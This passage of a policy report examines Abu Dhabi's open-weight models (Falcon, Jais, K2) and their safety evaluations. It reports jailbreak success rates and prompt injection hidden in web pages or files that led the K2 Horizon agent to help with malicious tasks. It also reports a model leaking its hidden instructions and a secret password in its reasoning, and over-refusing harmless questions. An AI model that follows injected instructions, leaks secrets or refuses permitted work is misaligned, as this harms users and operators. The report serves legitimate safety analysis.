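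Anwar and colleagues tested Jais 2 on an Arabic benchmark of about 5,800 risky questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5 judging the answers. On the general questions, whose topics include malicious uses and hazardous information, the larger Jais 2 model answered safely 82.8% of the time. Qwen2.5 did slightly better, at 84.7%. TII's Falcon-H1, with 34 billion parameters, scored 79.9%, which suggests that TII trains its models to handle such questions, though it writes little about doing so.

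The team then repeated the test with a safety system prompt:

| Unsafe answers from Jais 2 70B | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General questions | 17.2% | 12.0% |
| Regional questions, judged from a government perspective | 11.3% | 0.9% |
| Regional questions, judged from an opposition perspective | 6.7% | 0.2% |

The prompt almost eliminated unsafe answers on regional politics but removed less than a third of those on general risks. The English version explicitly forbids help with explosives, toxic agents, weapons and cyberattacks. The Arabic version has only a general ban on harmful or illegal information and gives more space to strict neutrality on politics and culture.

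In the regional half of the test, one of the questions used to grade an answer's safety is whether it will "confirm the country's narrative" in disputes over territory and resources. An answer can fail on that question without endangering anyone. The team also loosened another grading question so that either a balanced answer or a refusal would pass, after finding that many harmless answers were marked unsafe under the original version. This was a sensible correction, but it means their scores can't be compared with those in the original study.

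More importantly for open weights, these tests measure whether the model refuses. A dangerous capability test would first remove the refusals and then measure what the model can do. G42 has a written policy on capability thresholds, but Anwar and colleagues report no such biological or cyber tests in their account of safety. G42 may have run them privately. They would probably have found nothing alarming, because the model was weaker in English than its 2024 rivals.

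### The reasons given for releasing the weights

In 2023 the partners said they wanted to promote research on Arabic models and let organisations in the region run private copies. Sahu and colleagues also argued that closed models have privacy and safety risks too, because outsiders can't inspect them. They admitted that their safeguards were "not foolproof" and urged anyone deploying Jais to test it further. Anwar and colleagues give similar reasons for releasing Jais 2. Neither team describes a result that would have made it withhold the weights.

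Inception now requires users to log in and share their contact details before downloading the 70-billion-parameter chat model from its *Jais-2* page. The page also lists uses that Inception considers inappropriate, including extremist content and illegal activity. As with Falcon 180B, people could avoid the login by using a copy posted elsewhere.

### Nanda and Sherkala

The partners have used the same approach for other countries' languages. Nanda is a Hindi model with 10 billion parameters, and Sherkala is a Kazakh model with 8 billion. Both were adapted from Meta's Llama 3 models, much as the 2024 Jais 70B was adapted from Llama 2. Inception had presented that method as suitable for other languages with limited training text.

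These models add little risk because the underlying Llama weights were already public. Kazakhstan also did not depend on Abu Dhabi for a Kazakh-language model. *BYOL* (2026), a paper on adding languages to existing models, cites a Kazakh version of Llama 3.1 that Kazakhstan's Nazarbayev University released in 2024.

Nanda and Sherkala set a precedent for how Abu Dhabi's developers share models with partner countries. Their developers put the weights online for everyone, though a developer could instead give them privately to a foreign government or university under a contract that limits who may use them. If a model were dangerous, the choice between public release and a private contract would be crucial.

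### What G42 keeps closed

Jais is an open-weight model, but the partners have not published everything used to develop it. The 2023 release consisted of a base model and a chat model. It left out the Arabic training corpus and the versions with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters that the team had also tested. The corpus contained an in-house collection of news articles, and the team had extended it using its own translation system. For Jais 2, Anwar and colleagues compare three public collections of English web text but call them only "Corpus 1", "Corpus 2" and "Corpus 3", so outsiders can't tell which one they chose.

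G42's main business is closed in the ordinary sense that customers pay for services and do not get the software behind them. Its subsidiary Presight sells data analysis to governments and companies, and another, Core42, sells cloud computing. The partners do not mention withholding a stronger version of Jais, for safety or for profit, in any of the model's releases.

So far G42 has had little to lose by giving Jais away. Few customers would pay much for a model that trails free alternatives in English, while a respected Arabic model brings attention to Inception and to the computing services that G42 sells. G42 would have more to lose by releasing a model near the frontier, because it could otherwise charge for access, and competitors could host the free copy. MBZUAI gains more from publication, since a university builds its reputation on work that others can read and use. If G42 offered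 its best model only through an API, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it did so because the model was dangerous or to earn revenue, unless it published its test results.

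## K2 and the move to fully open release

MBZUAI publishes more of its work than TII or G42, and it now builds the largest models that Abu Dhabi releases. If any of the three ever publishes a model that crosses a dangerous capability threshold, that model will probably be a future version of K2.

K2 is unrelated to Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2 has a reasoning version called Kimi K2 Thinking, which is easily confused with MBZUAI's K2 Think. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than seven times as many as the largest K2 Horizon model, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

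### From one model to a family of six

The first K2 came out in 2024 under the name LLM360, a project to publish everything that goes into making a language model. Its researchers call this kind of release "360-open". They had already released two 7-billion-parameter models, Amber and Crystal. K2 was much larger, at 65 billion parameters, and *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training it from scratch. *K2-V2* (2025), the K2 Team's paper on a later model, classes TII's Falcon as merely open-weight.

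MBZUAI and G42 (2025) launched K2 Think, a reasoning system with 32 billion parameters, on 9 September 2025. IFM built it by further training Qwen2.5, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rather than the 2024 model with a similar name. IFM published the new weights and the code for training and running the system, but it could not publish the base model's training data, which only Alibaba had.

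IFM trained the next release, K2-V2, from scratch instead of building on a foreign base model. K2-V2 has 70 billion parameters and came out on 5 December 2025, according to Artificial Analysis' *K2-V2の知能、性能、料金の分析*. Its training data was mostly English web text, but about 2% was Arabic text from the Jais project, so the K2 and Jais families share some data as well as an institution.

K2 Think V2 followed on 27 January 2026, this time built on K2-V2. MBZUAI (2026) announced it with G42 and Cerebras, and called it the first K2 Think to be open from end to end. In MBZUAI's longer post, *K2 Think V2* (2026), IFM describes the model as "fully sovereign", meaning that IFM controlled every stage of training. It still used some foreign material. Some of the science questions in the training data came from an Nvidia dataset, and IFM had used a small model from the French company Mistral to write question-and-answer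 pairs for K2-V2. The European Open Source AI Index lists the finished model under Apache 2.0.

K2 Horizon, launched on 3 September 2026, is a set of six models. Four are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token. The other two are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. The flagship sends each token to 8 of its 192 experts, so it uses only about 23 billion of its 375 billion parameters at a time. This makes it much cheaper to train and run than a dense model of the same size.

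| Model | Released | Parameters | Starting point | What IFM or LLM360 published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K2 | 2024 | 65 billion | From scratch | Weights, data and code |
| K2 Think | September 2025 | 32 billion | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 | Weights, training and inference code |
| K2-V2 | December 2025 | 70 billion | From scratch | Weights, data and training history |
| K2 Think V2 | January 2026 | 70 billion | K2-V2 | Weights, data and code |
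| K2 Horizon | September 2026 | 0.9 to 375 billion | From scratch | Weights at launch, the rest by 17 November |

### The argument over K2 Think's scores

When MBZUAI and G42 launched the first K2 Think, they claimed it outperformed flagship reasoning models 20 times its size. The main evidence was a combined score on four sets of mathematics problems, with IFM weighting each set by its number of questions.

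Researchers at ETH Zurich's SRI Lab disputed the claim within days, in a post called *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think*. They argued that some test problems were also in the training data. They also objected that K2 Think was scored on the best of several answers, chosen with help from a second model, while the other models were scored on one attempt. They concluded that, on a fair comparison, K2 Think was a reasonable model for its size but did not match the much larger models.

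IFM does not mention the criticism in its post on K2 Think V2, but it says it removed from the new training data problems that overlapped with its main benchmarks. It also relies more on an outside tester, Artificial Analysis, which scored K2 Think V2 four points above K2-V2 on its general index. When the model didn't know an answer, it made one up 52% of the time, down from 89%.

Boasting about a model's mathematical ability does little harm, but a developer would also rely on its own measurements when deciding whether to publish a dangerous model. The ETH researchers could look for overlaps because K2 Think's training problems were public. Outsiders could not check a developer's private biosecurity test in the same way.

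### What IFM published for K2 Horizon, and when

At the launch, MBZUAI prematurely announced that every K2 Horizon model came with its weights, code, training data and methodology. In *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, the model card for a compressed version of the flagship, IFM wrote that it had released the final checkpoint and would release the intermediate checkpoints, data and training code later.

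The rest was out by 17 November, according to *K2-Horizon*, the technical report on the models (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). It lists checkpoints from every stage of training, the pre-training data, the logs, and all the code for training, evaluation and infrastructure. The team also released the pipelines that produced the data, which other open developers rarely do. Those pipelines generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text.

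K2 Horizon took up to eleven weeks to become fully open. A developer could use such an interval as a precaution by withholding the weights, the riskiest component, until outsiders had tested the model, but IFM released the weights first.

IFM also made the models easier to run. It recommends a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips for the flagship at full precision, but it also published a 4-bit version that takes up less than a third of the space and scores only about half a point lower on average across seven benchmarks. A compressed version of the 36-billion-parameter model needs 26.5 gigabytes of memory and produces about 60 tokens a second on a high-end Apple desktop, which is faster than most people read. When a developer compresses its largest models, it lowers the hardware costs that would otherwise limit their misuse.

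### What outsiders can learn from a fully open model

An outsider who has only the weights can prompt the model and examine its internal workings, but can only guess at what data it was trained on unless the developer releases that data too.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a fully open American model, for benchmark questions. Developers usually remove test questions from their training data by searching for matching strings of words, which misses reworded questions. Spiesberger and colleagues searched by meaning instead and found equivalents for 78% of the problems in CodeForces, a collection of programming contest problems. A high score on those problems may partly reflect memory, and nobody could have established this from the weights alone.

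Researchers could use the same method to study dangerous capabilities. Suppose a K2 model turned out to be good at planning virology experiments. IFM's data for K2-V2 included about 107 billion words of papers from PubMed and three other archives. Researchers could find and remove the papers containing laboratory protocols, train a smaller model on the remaining data and see whether the ability disappeared. They could also test the intermediate checkpoints to find out when the ability emerged. If it came from a small set of documents, other developers could filter them out too.

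This is a real benefit, and closed developers offer outsiders nothing comparable. However, the research would come too late for the model that prompted it, because its weights would already be public.

### What it gives someone who wants to rebuild or extend a model

Most misuse needs only the weights. The extra material matters more to a well-funded group that wants to train a model further. *K2-V2* explains that a model tends to lose some of its older abilities when it learns a new subject. The usual remedy is to mix some of the original training data with the new, which works best when the developer has published that data. IFM presents this as a benefit of its release and writes that its records remove the guesswork from such training. A hospital could use them to adapt K2 to medicine while preserving its other abilities, and a weapons programme could use them in the same way.

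IFM has also released RL360, its software for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the software rewards the attempts that succeed. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check success automatically, such as whether a program passes a test or whether an attack has broken into a practice server. A group with enough chips and a collection of vulnerable practice systems could use RL360 to train a model to attack them. Other reinforcement learning software is already public, though, so RL360 saves such a group some work but doesn't give it a new ability.

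Publishing the data pipelines could also weaken data filtering as a safeguard. If IFM built a filter for dangerous material and published it, readers could see what the filter removed, find similar documents elsewhere and train the model on them. This concern may still be distant, because IFM's description of how it cleaned K2-V2's web text covers language, quality, personal information and duplicates, but not hazardous biology.

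The intermediate checkpoints include versions from before the model was trained to refuse harmful requests, but so does any release with a base model, such as Jais. The checkpoints therefore add less risk than one might expect.

### How much compute the models took

The published figures are enough to estimate the training compute with the formula used for Jais 2, six FLOP per parameter per token, counting only the parameters active for each token. About two of the six operations are used to make a prediction, and the other four to work out how to correct the weights.

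IFM pre-trained K2-V2 on 12.25 trillion tokens, then used about 2.7 trillion more in a mid-training stage that added longer documents and examples of reasoning. Total training compute is estimated at about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens), of which pre-training accounts for 5.1 × 10²⁴.

Liu and colleagues trained the flagship K2 Horizon model on 15.1 trillion tokens, followed by 1.9 trillion in mid-training. With 23.6 billion active parameters, its training compute was about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. vLLM's *K2 Horizon 375B*, a guide to running the model, lists 26.7 billion active parameters, apparently because it includes the tables that turn tokens into numbers. Using that count raises the estimate to 2.7 × 10²⁴. Four of the smaller models were trained on a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, and using that figure for the flagship would overestimate its compute at about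 3 × 10²⁴.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Jais 2 70B | 70 billion | 2.2 trillion | 0.9 × 10²⁴ |
| K2-V2 | 70 billion | 15.0 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| K2 Horizon 32B | 32 billion | 23.8 trillion | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |
| K2 Horizon 375B | 23.6 billion | 17.0 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |

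The true totals are somewhat higher because the formula leaves out reinforcement learning, synthetic text generation and any training the developers threw away. The flagship was unstable enough that the team returned it to an earlier checkpoint 40 times during pre-training.

All five models were trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold above which European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, though K2-V2 is within a factor of two of it. The table also shows that compute is only a rough guide to ability. K2 Horizon's 32-billion-parameter model took almost twice as much compute as the flagship, which is better at most tasks. Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that is now outdated, also took more compute than the flagship.

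These numbers allow a rough estimate of what it would cost to rebuild the flagship from IFM's published data and code. An H200 chip can sustain perhaps 400 trillion operations a second in training, so the run would take about 1.7 million chip-hours, or ten weeks on a thousand chips. At a rental price of $3 per chip-hour, it would cost about $5 million, not counting any failures. A group rebuilding the model would not have to pay to generate the synthetic text again.

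The cost of rebuilding a model matters only if its weights are not freely available. If MBZUAI withheld the weights of a dangerous model but still published the data and code in the name of open science, a government could afford to make its own copy. To keep such a model from other states, MBZUAI would have to withhold the data and code as well.

IFM trained both K2-V2 and K2 Horizon on American chips, Nvidia H200s. It also backed up K2 Horizon's checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage, so an American company was storing the weights before the public had them.

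### How capable K2 Horizon is

The flagship scored 31 on a general index of ability in Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*, where the median for open-weight models with more than 150 billion parameters was 18. This is a strong result but well short of the best open models. Kimi K3, the leading open model in July 2026, scored 57 on the company's index that month. Artificial Analysis occasionally revises the index, so the two scores may not be exactly comparable, but a revision is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

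IFM's own results support this. Its model card compares the flagship with GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on 17 measures, and GLM 5.2 is ahead on 14, often narrowly.

| Test | K2 Horizon 375B | GLM 5.2 | GPT 5.6 Luna (closed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (working at a computer's command line) | 70.2% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 87.3% | 89.5% | 91.1% |
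| CritPt (research-level physics) | 8.6% | 20.9% | 21.0% |
| Toolathlon Verified (using many software tools) | 65.3% | 59.9% | 67.5% |

None of these benchmarks tests for dangerous capabilities. Terminal-Bench comes closest to testing the skills a hacker needs, and GPQA includes biology and chemistry. Someone looking for help with an attack could already get a model for free that scored slightly better on both. The marginal risk of publishing K2 Horizon's flagship was therefore probably small, even if nobody checked.

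The small models may deserve more attention. The 7-billion-parameter version, which MBZUAI describes as small enough for a phone, solved 72.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, an older test of fixing bugs in real software. Until recently, this level of ability required a data centre. Liu and colleagues obtained the score using an add-on that speeds up the model without changing its answers.

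### Safety tests of K2-V2 and K2 Think V2

IFM has published more safety results for K2 than TII has for Falcon. For K2-V2 it used 72 sets of prompts, including harmful requests, attempts to trick the model into answering them (known as jailbreaks), and harmless questions that merely look dangerous. The model gave the desired answer to 12,702 of 14,700 prompts, or 86.41%. (IFM writes that it took 200 prompts from each set, which would make 14,400. It does not explain the difference.)

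The model did best on topics that matter for weapons. More than 97% of its answers in both chemistry and biology were safe, compared with 89.8% on privacy. As with Jais 2, these scores mostly measure refusal rather than the model's knowledge of pathogens.

IFM admits several problems with K2-V2. The model was so cautious that it scored 0.11 out of 1 on one set of harmless questions and 0.41 on another. More than half of its weakest results came from jailbreaks, and IFM acknowledges that a determined user can bypass the safeguards of even its strongest checkpoints. The model also reveals its hidden instructions easily, because IFM saw no reason to train a fully open model to conceal them.

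The model can also reveal secrets in the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In one test, it had to keep a password secret, and it sometimes gave a correct final answer but wrote the password in its reasoning. A company that hosts a model can hide the reasoning from users, but people who run their own copy can read all of it.

IFM reported that K2 Think V2 refused 89.5% of requests to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws. IFM grouped its results into four areas and rated the risk in three of them "Low". It rated the fourth, which covers privacy, personal data and physical safety, "Critical", with a safety rate of 83%.

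That label reflects only how often the model answered safely and is unrelated to OpenAI's "Critical" tier. A score of 83% is mediocre but not catastrophic. Still, IFM gave one area its worst published rating and released the weights in the same announcement. It wrote that the model performed satisfactorily in that area and had room for improvement, and it did not mention any rating that would have delayed the release.

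### Whether anyone tested K2 Horizon for dangerous capabilities

There is no published evidence that IFM tested K2 Horizon for biological capability before or after its release. Liu and colleagues write that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uplift (the extra help a model gives someone making such weapons) is "out of scope" of their evaluation, which also excludes deception and persuasion.

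They did test how the models respond to cyberattack requests, but this was again mainly a test of refusal. It was part of a large set of chat tests, with 16,458 prompts for each model and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra as judge. The flagship's average was the same as K2-V2's, for quite different reasons:

| Chat safety score (out of 1, higher is better) | K2-V2 | K2 Horizon 375B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | 0.901 | 0.901 |
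| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.967 | 0.918 |
| Cybersecurity and data protection | 0.911 | 0.828 |
| Answering harmless requests | 0.637 | 0.800 |

K2 Horizon is more helpful and easier to misuse than its predecessor. It scored 0.760 on a test of requests for help with cyberattacks, which Liu and colleagues call its weakest area among direct requests for harm. They also warn that real attackers would do better than these scores imply, because the researchers used fixed prompts, while an attacker can adapt to the model's answers.

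The team also wrote four tests about the UAE. One consists of hostile requests about government bodies, members of the royal family, charities and critical infrastructure, and the flagship refused 99.5% of them. A national university can reasonably test for local risks that foreign benchmarks miss. But IFM built these tests from scratch while leaving out tests for biological weapons, which other developers have run for years.

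The most worrying results come from tests of the model as an agent with a browser, files and the ability to run code. The team gave it 254 malicious tasks in a sealed environment, and it provided meaningful help on about 42% of them. The figure was 62.5% when the harmful instruction was hidden in a web page or file that the model read during an innocent task. The model fully refused only 30% of direct requests for malicious work on files, compared with 85% for GLM 5.2.

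Liu and colleagues call the underlying fault "shallow safety". The models react to words that sound like an attack but often fail to recognise a harmful action described in plain language. The researchers found the same pattern at every size, so a larger model trained in the same way would probably have it too.

These agent tests are the closest the report comes to testing cyber capability, but they mix willingness with ability. A model can fail to complete an attack because it refuses or because it isn't good enough. Liu and colleagues note that their 32-billion-parameter model matches the flagship's safety score partly because it is worse at completing tasks of any kind. A proper capability test would measure ability separately from willingness and use problems that challenge skilled attackers.

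It is also unclear when the safety tests took place. Liu and colleagues give no dates for the tests, and the model card mentions none. They last consulted the documentation for their agent software on 21 September, more than two weeks after the launch, though this may only be when someone wrote up the method. IFM may have run other tests privately. It had no public obligation to test the model, since MBZUAI did not sign the 2024 Seoul commitments on frontier AI safety.

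Liu and colleagues conclude that the larger models are suitable for chat if the operator adds safeguards. For agents, they recommend human approval of important actions and tight limits on access to files and code. They write that their results do not support leaving any K2 Horizon model to work unattended. The advice is candid and sensible, but Apache 2.0 does not require anyone to follow it, and people had been able to download the models for eleven weeks before the advice appeared.

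## Why Abu Dhabi gives its models away

Officials in Abu Dhabi have promoted open source since the first Falcon release, and they usually justify it by citing the benefits to the country. Their reasons make sense for models that trail the world's best, as all of Abu Dhabi's have so far. If a model could help someone build a weapon, some of those reasons would still favour publishing it, but others would favour withholding it.

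### Standing and recruitment

Reputation is the best-documented reason. Faisal Al Bannai, the secretary general of ATRC, decided to put Falcon online for free because he expected it to make the UAE more credible in AI and attract talent, according to TIME's 2024 profile *Faisal Al Bannai*. He told the magazine that two years earlier, not many people would have put the UAE "on the map of AI".

TIME's *Desert Power* reports that the government paid several million dollars to train the model, and that Al Bannai thought a better reputation would be enough of a return. He said that 25 people had built the model. Philipp Schmid, a researcher at Hugging Face, told TIME that the UAE had not been well known for training models, but that "by more or less the next day" people in the field knew it could.

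The releases also have an economic side. The National (2023) described TII's work as part of the effort to make the UAE less dependent on oil, and Gulf Business reported that G42 said Jais would cement Abu Dhabi's position as an AI hub. A free model earns nothing directly, so it helps the economy mainly by attracting researchers and companies.

The country's leaders have personally promoted the releases. Shortly before K2 Think came out, an announcement on the president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae (2025), called it the world's most advanced open-source reasoning model. Sheikh Tahnoon described it as a significant step in advancing AI "from the UAE to the world", according to The National's *UAE’s MBZUAI launches K2 Think, a smaller AI system to rival OpenAI* (2025).

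Full openness also lets MBZUAI rank first in a category. When K2 Think V2 came out, Micah Hill-Smith, chief executive of Artificial Analysis, called it the most intelligent model at its level of openness, according to the Financial Times' *UAE launches ‘sovereign’ open AI model to counter Chinese rivals*. MBZUAI had paid his company to test the model before the launch. Jasper Dekoninck, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, pointed out that being the best fully open model was a smaller achievement than it sounded, because few other models met the criteria. MBZUAI later called K2 Horizon the largest fully open release in AI history, a claim that did not depend on outperforming Kimi K3.

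A model near the frontier would depend less on openness for attention. If a future K2 matched the best closed models, MBZUAI could publish its scores, let outsiders test it through an API and get much of the credit without releasing the weights. The institute might lose some researchers if it withheld them, because some had joined to be able to publish everything they built. But the first open model to match the best closed models would get more attention than anything Abu Dhabi has released, so MBZUAI would still be tempted to release the weights.

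The same publicity would make a disaster worse for the UAE. Al Bannai's institute named Falcon after the national bird, and MBZUAI is named after the president. If terrorists used one of these models in an attack, news reports around the world would mention where it came from. Prestige is therefore a reason to release models as long as the leadership thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, but it could become a reason for secrecy once the leadership sees a bad test result.

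### Countries that want another supplier

Al Bannai also argues that other countries need an open alternative to the large companies' products. According to The BrandBerries, he said at an open-source AI summit hosted by TII that the company behind a closed model controls both the model and the data that customers supply. TII's Hakim Hacid said that AI "shouldn’t be controlled by a handful of people", as Combs (2024) reported in *In Abu Dhabi, proponents of open-source AI development make their case*.

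Serbia, Uzbekistan and the Brazilian state of São Paulo made deals with the UAE to use its models, according to TIME. In Rest of World's *The UAE is giving away its advanced AI*, which TII reposted on its website, Hacid said that schools, governments and businesses in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America had shown strong interest in Falcon. Neither account gives figures for how widely these governments use it.

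The pitch varies with the audience. Rest of World presented the UAE as a neutral power between the United States and China. But Eric Xing, MBZUAI's president, called the country a "strong island" of American alignment in *What Eric Xing's Abu Dhabi project says about the next phase* (Goldman, 2025). In January 2026 he told the Financial Times that K2 was filling a void because "the western community" had no answer to Chinese open-weight models. A free download suits both an Uzbek ministry that may care most about not depending on a superpower and an American start-up that may just want a good model that isn't Chinese.

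Analysts generally think the strategy has worked. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, told the Financial Times that K2's transparency had won its developers respect among open-source programmers, and that the UAE continued to "punch above their weight". TRENDS Research & Advisory, a think tank in Abu Dhabi, considers openness perhaps Falcon's most outstanding feature, though its praise counts for less because Falcon is its own government's project. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How the UAE Is Building a Different Model of AI Power* describes open source as central to the UAE's plan for technological independence.

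Abu Dhabi could pursue much of this diplomacy without publishing the weights. It could give them to a friendly government under a private contract, and the gift might be worth more if other countries could not get it. But that copy would be only as secure as the ministry holding it. API access would be safer, but it would put Abu Dhabi in the position of the controlling company that Al Bannai warns about. A country that wanted independence would have little reason to prefer an Emirati API to an American one.

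### Reassuring Washington and users

In MBZUAI's *Q&A with Eric Xing* (2024), Xing answered questions about the university's links to China, including one about its access to chips that the United States bans from export to China. He said that MBZUAI had bought its chips legally, that its projects were open-source and that it strictly controlled access to its facilities.

Xing didn't explain how open source helps. Presumably, a university that publishes its work has fewer secrets to pass to a Chinese partner, and American officials can see what it used the chips for. Publishing a model also gives it to Chinese developers, which weakens the argument, but this matters little while they have better models of their own.

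Openness also fits the role that Xing wants the university to play. He told Goldman that MBZUAI was an "ambassador center" for American research norms, including open source, and that the United States needed such institutions if it wanted influence in AI. The White House was about to publish an AI plan the week the interview appeared, and a draft of it promoted open-weight development, which was roughly what MBZUAI was doing.

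G42 has even more reason to stay on good terms with Washington. In January 2026 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, appeared at Davos with David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, according to PR Newswire's *U.S. AI Advisor Sacks Highlights UAE and G42 as Critical Partners* (2026). The announcement praised American chip approvals and a planned joint AI campus in the UAE.

Xing emphasises that ordinary users can find out how K2 was made. He told the Financial Times that using even an open-weight model of unknown origin carried a "non-trivial risk", and that because MBZUAI publishes the data and recipe, "there is nothing we can hide". A company that downloads K2 can search the training data for material it objects to, which it can't do with most Chinese or American models.

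If a model crossed a dangerous capability threshold, this motive would become a reason not to release it. American officials may be glad that they can inspect K2, but they would be alarmed if Iran or North Korea could download a model that gives expert help with a pathogen. MBZUAI could instead let the American government examine such a model privately and arrange similar access for large customers. This would still provide most of the reassurance, without angering the country that supplies MBZUAI's chips.

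### Openness as a scientific principle

When MBZUAI launched K2 Horizon, Xing said that progress in AI depends on people being able to examine and improve the technology as well as use it through an API. He said a technology this important should be "built with the world, not kept from it". TII gives a vaguer reason for its open releases on its Falcon website, saying it believes innovation "should be allowed to flourish".

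MBZUAI has put considerable work into backing up its public claims of openness. Liu and colleagues report that it released 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data and 17 code repositories for K2 Horizon. Releasing the weights alone would have earned most of the publicity, so the extra effort suggests that the researchers care about openness for its own sake, or at least that MBZUAI wants to recruit people who do.

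Goldman reports that Xing also sees openness as a strategy for helping countries outside the United States and China, putting pressure on closed developers and building the UAE's credibility. If he came to think that a particular release would damage that credibility, his strategic aims would conflict with the principle of openness, and his statements don't make clear which he would follow.

The principle of open science has exceptions, so it does not favour releasing models at every level of capability. Biologists publish almost everything, but they generally accept limits on publishing work that would make a virus deadlier. A university could likewise limit the release of a dangerous model and still call itself open.

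### What state funding changes

Abu Dhabi has given up less money by publishing its models than it may seem. Few customers would pay much for K2 when a better model is free. Artificial Analysis scored the K2 Horizon flagship at 47 on launch day, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026), compared with 57 for Kimi K3 in July. (The tester's later figure of 31 for the flagship probably reflects a harder version of the index. The real gap is likely closer to ten points than to 26.)

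Private companies also give strong models away, so a developer doesn't need state backing to do it. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) describes how Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 and had to stop taking new subscribers three days later because it lacked computing capacity. Moonshot still planned to publish the weights within ten days of the unveiling. Other companies could then run the model on their own computers, which would spread it much further than Moonshot could alone.

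State funding matters because it lets a developer lose more money. By the time a model is ready to release, the training money is spent whether or not the developer publishes the weights, so publishing sacrifices future revenue. Suppose a model cost $10 million to train and would earn $20 million if closed, but only $5 million, from related services, if open. A company that published it would end up $5 million short and might not be able to pay for its next model. A government could cover the shortfall, and would find this worthwhile if it valued the reputation gained at more than the $15 million in lost revenue.

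Abu Dhabi would give up much more money by releasing the weights of a frontier model. If, for illustration, the model could earn $2 billion closed and $100 million open, the reputation and influence gained from releasing it would have to be worth $1.9 billion. The releases of Falcon and K2 are therefore weak evidence of what Abu Dhabi would do with a model that customers badly wanted.

In 2024 Al Bannai announced a Falcon Foundation with $300 million to support open-source AI, according to Middle East AI News' *Could Falcon become the Linux of AI?*. That is many times the several million dollars it cost to train Falcon. TII had earlier offered free computing power for the best research proposals using Falcon 40B, and ATRC's commercial arm, VentureOne, offered more to turn good ideas into products, according to CXO Insight Middle East.

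ATRC also expects some money back. It set up a company called AI71. According to Amazon, AI71, TII and Amazon's cloud business aim to work together to sell ready-made AI systems to governments. Free Falcon models are good advertising for this business, because a ministry can try the model before paying anyone to install and maintain it.

State money also makes it easier to withhold a model. A company that has spent its investors' money on training is under pressure to sell the result, even if only through an API. TII or MBZUAI could keep a finished model unreleased, earn nothing from it and still have a budget the next year. G42 has less freedom to give a model away or withhold it, because it has American shareholders who expect a return.

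### What officials have said about dangerous models

Xing came closest to addressing the question at Davos in January 2026, when he discussed open source with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. According to Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026), Bengio supported open release for current systems but argued that it might become dangerous once AI could serve as a weapon, comparing it to publishing the DNA sequence of a deadly virus. Xing disagreed. The panel did not settle how capable a model would have to be before publishing it was too dangerous.

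In MBZUAI's *Eric Xing explores the 'next phase of intelligence' at Davos* (2026), Xing argued that information alone is rarely enough to cause physical harm. The idea of a nuclear bomb is public, he said, "but you cannot build it because you need to get the materials." Laboratories and regulators are further checkpoints. He added that keeping a model closed doesn't stop people from misusing it, and that opening it helps more people understand it.

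The checkpoints are real, but the argument doesn't work well for a model that has crossed a threshold, because if they were still enough to stop a novice from making a weapon, the model would not have crossed it. Cyberattacks also face far fewer physical obstacles, since shutting down a hospital's computers doesn't require uranium or a laboratory. People misuse closed models too, but the company that runs one can at least close their accounts.

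Xing's defence of openness may depend partly on his belief that current AI is weak. He told the same panel that AI systems were "not very robust and not very powerful". He has worried about dangerous AI before. In MBZUAI's *The head of Abu Dhabi’s AI university wants to defuse a tech ‘atomic bomb’*, from the time of GPT-3, he said that physicists do not build a bomb big enough to blow up the Earth, but AI researchers often don't know what will happen, "which is dangerous." His main complaint, though, was that people did not understand the models they built, and he would probably consider openness part of the solution.

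Hacid told Rest of World that TII can change Falcon's terms or add other governance measures if safety concerns arise, and that it is building tools to observe how people use the models and prevent misuse. Neither measure would stop someone with a private copy from misusing it. Hacid didn't mention withholding a model.

Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister for AI, has argued both against overregulating AI and for setting limits on it. These views are compatible, but neither is about model weights. He called Falcon one result of two decades of planning, according to Axios' *UAE wants to disrupt the AI superpowers* (2023). Later that year he compared overregulating AI to the resistance of calligraphers, which he said had kept the printing press out of the Middle East for nearly 200 years (Hetzner (2023), *World’s first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers*). In October 2024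 he warned that governments must set boundaries for AI or risk losing control of it (Alomar (2024), *AI will 'get out of hand' without boundaries, UAE minister warns*).

When MBZUAI and G42 launched K2 Think, G42's Peng Xiao called it "open, efficient and highly capable" and said it showed that smaller systems could rival the largest. If he is right, a dangerous model might also be small enough to run cheaply, which would make publishing it riskier. None of the officials says in these statements whether Abu Dhabi would publish a model that had crossed a dangerous capability threshold.

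### The case that releases would continue

A future K2 model could cross a threshold for dangerous abilities without standing out from other models, because the threshold is fixed and models that trail the leaders eventually reach it too. K2 currently trails the best Chinese open models. If that continues, people will probably be able to download another model with the same dangerous abilities before MBZUAI finishes its own.

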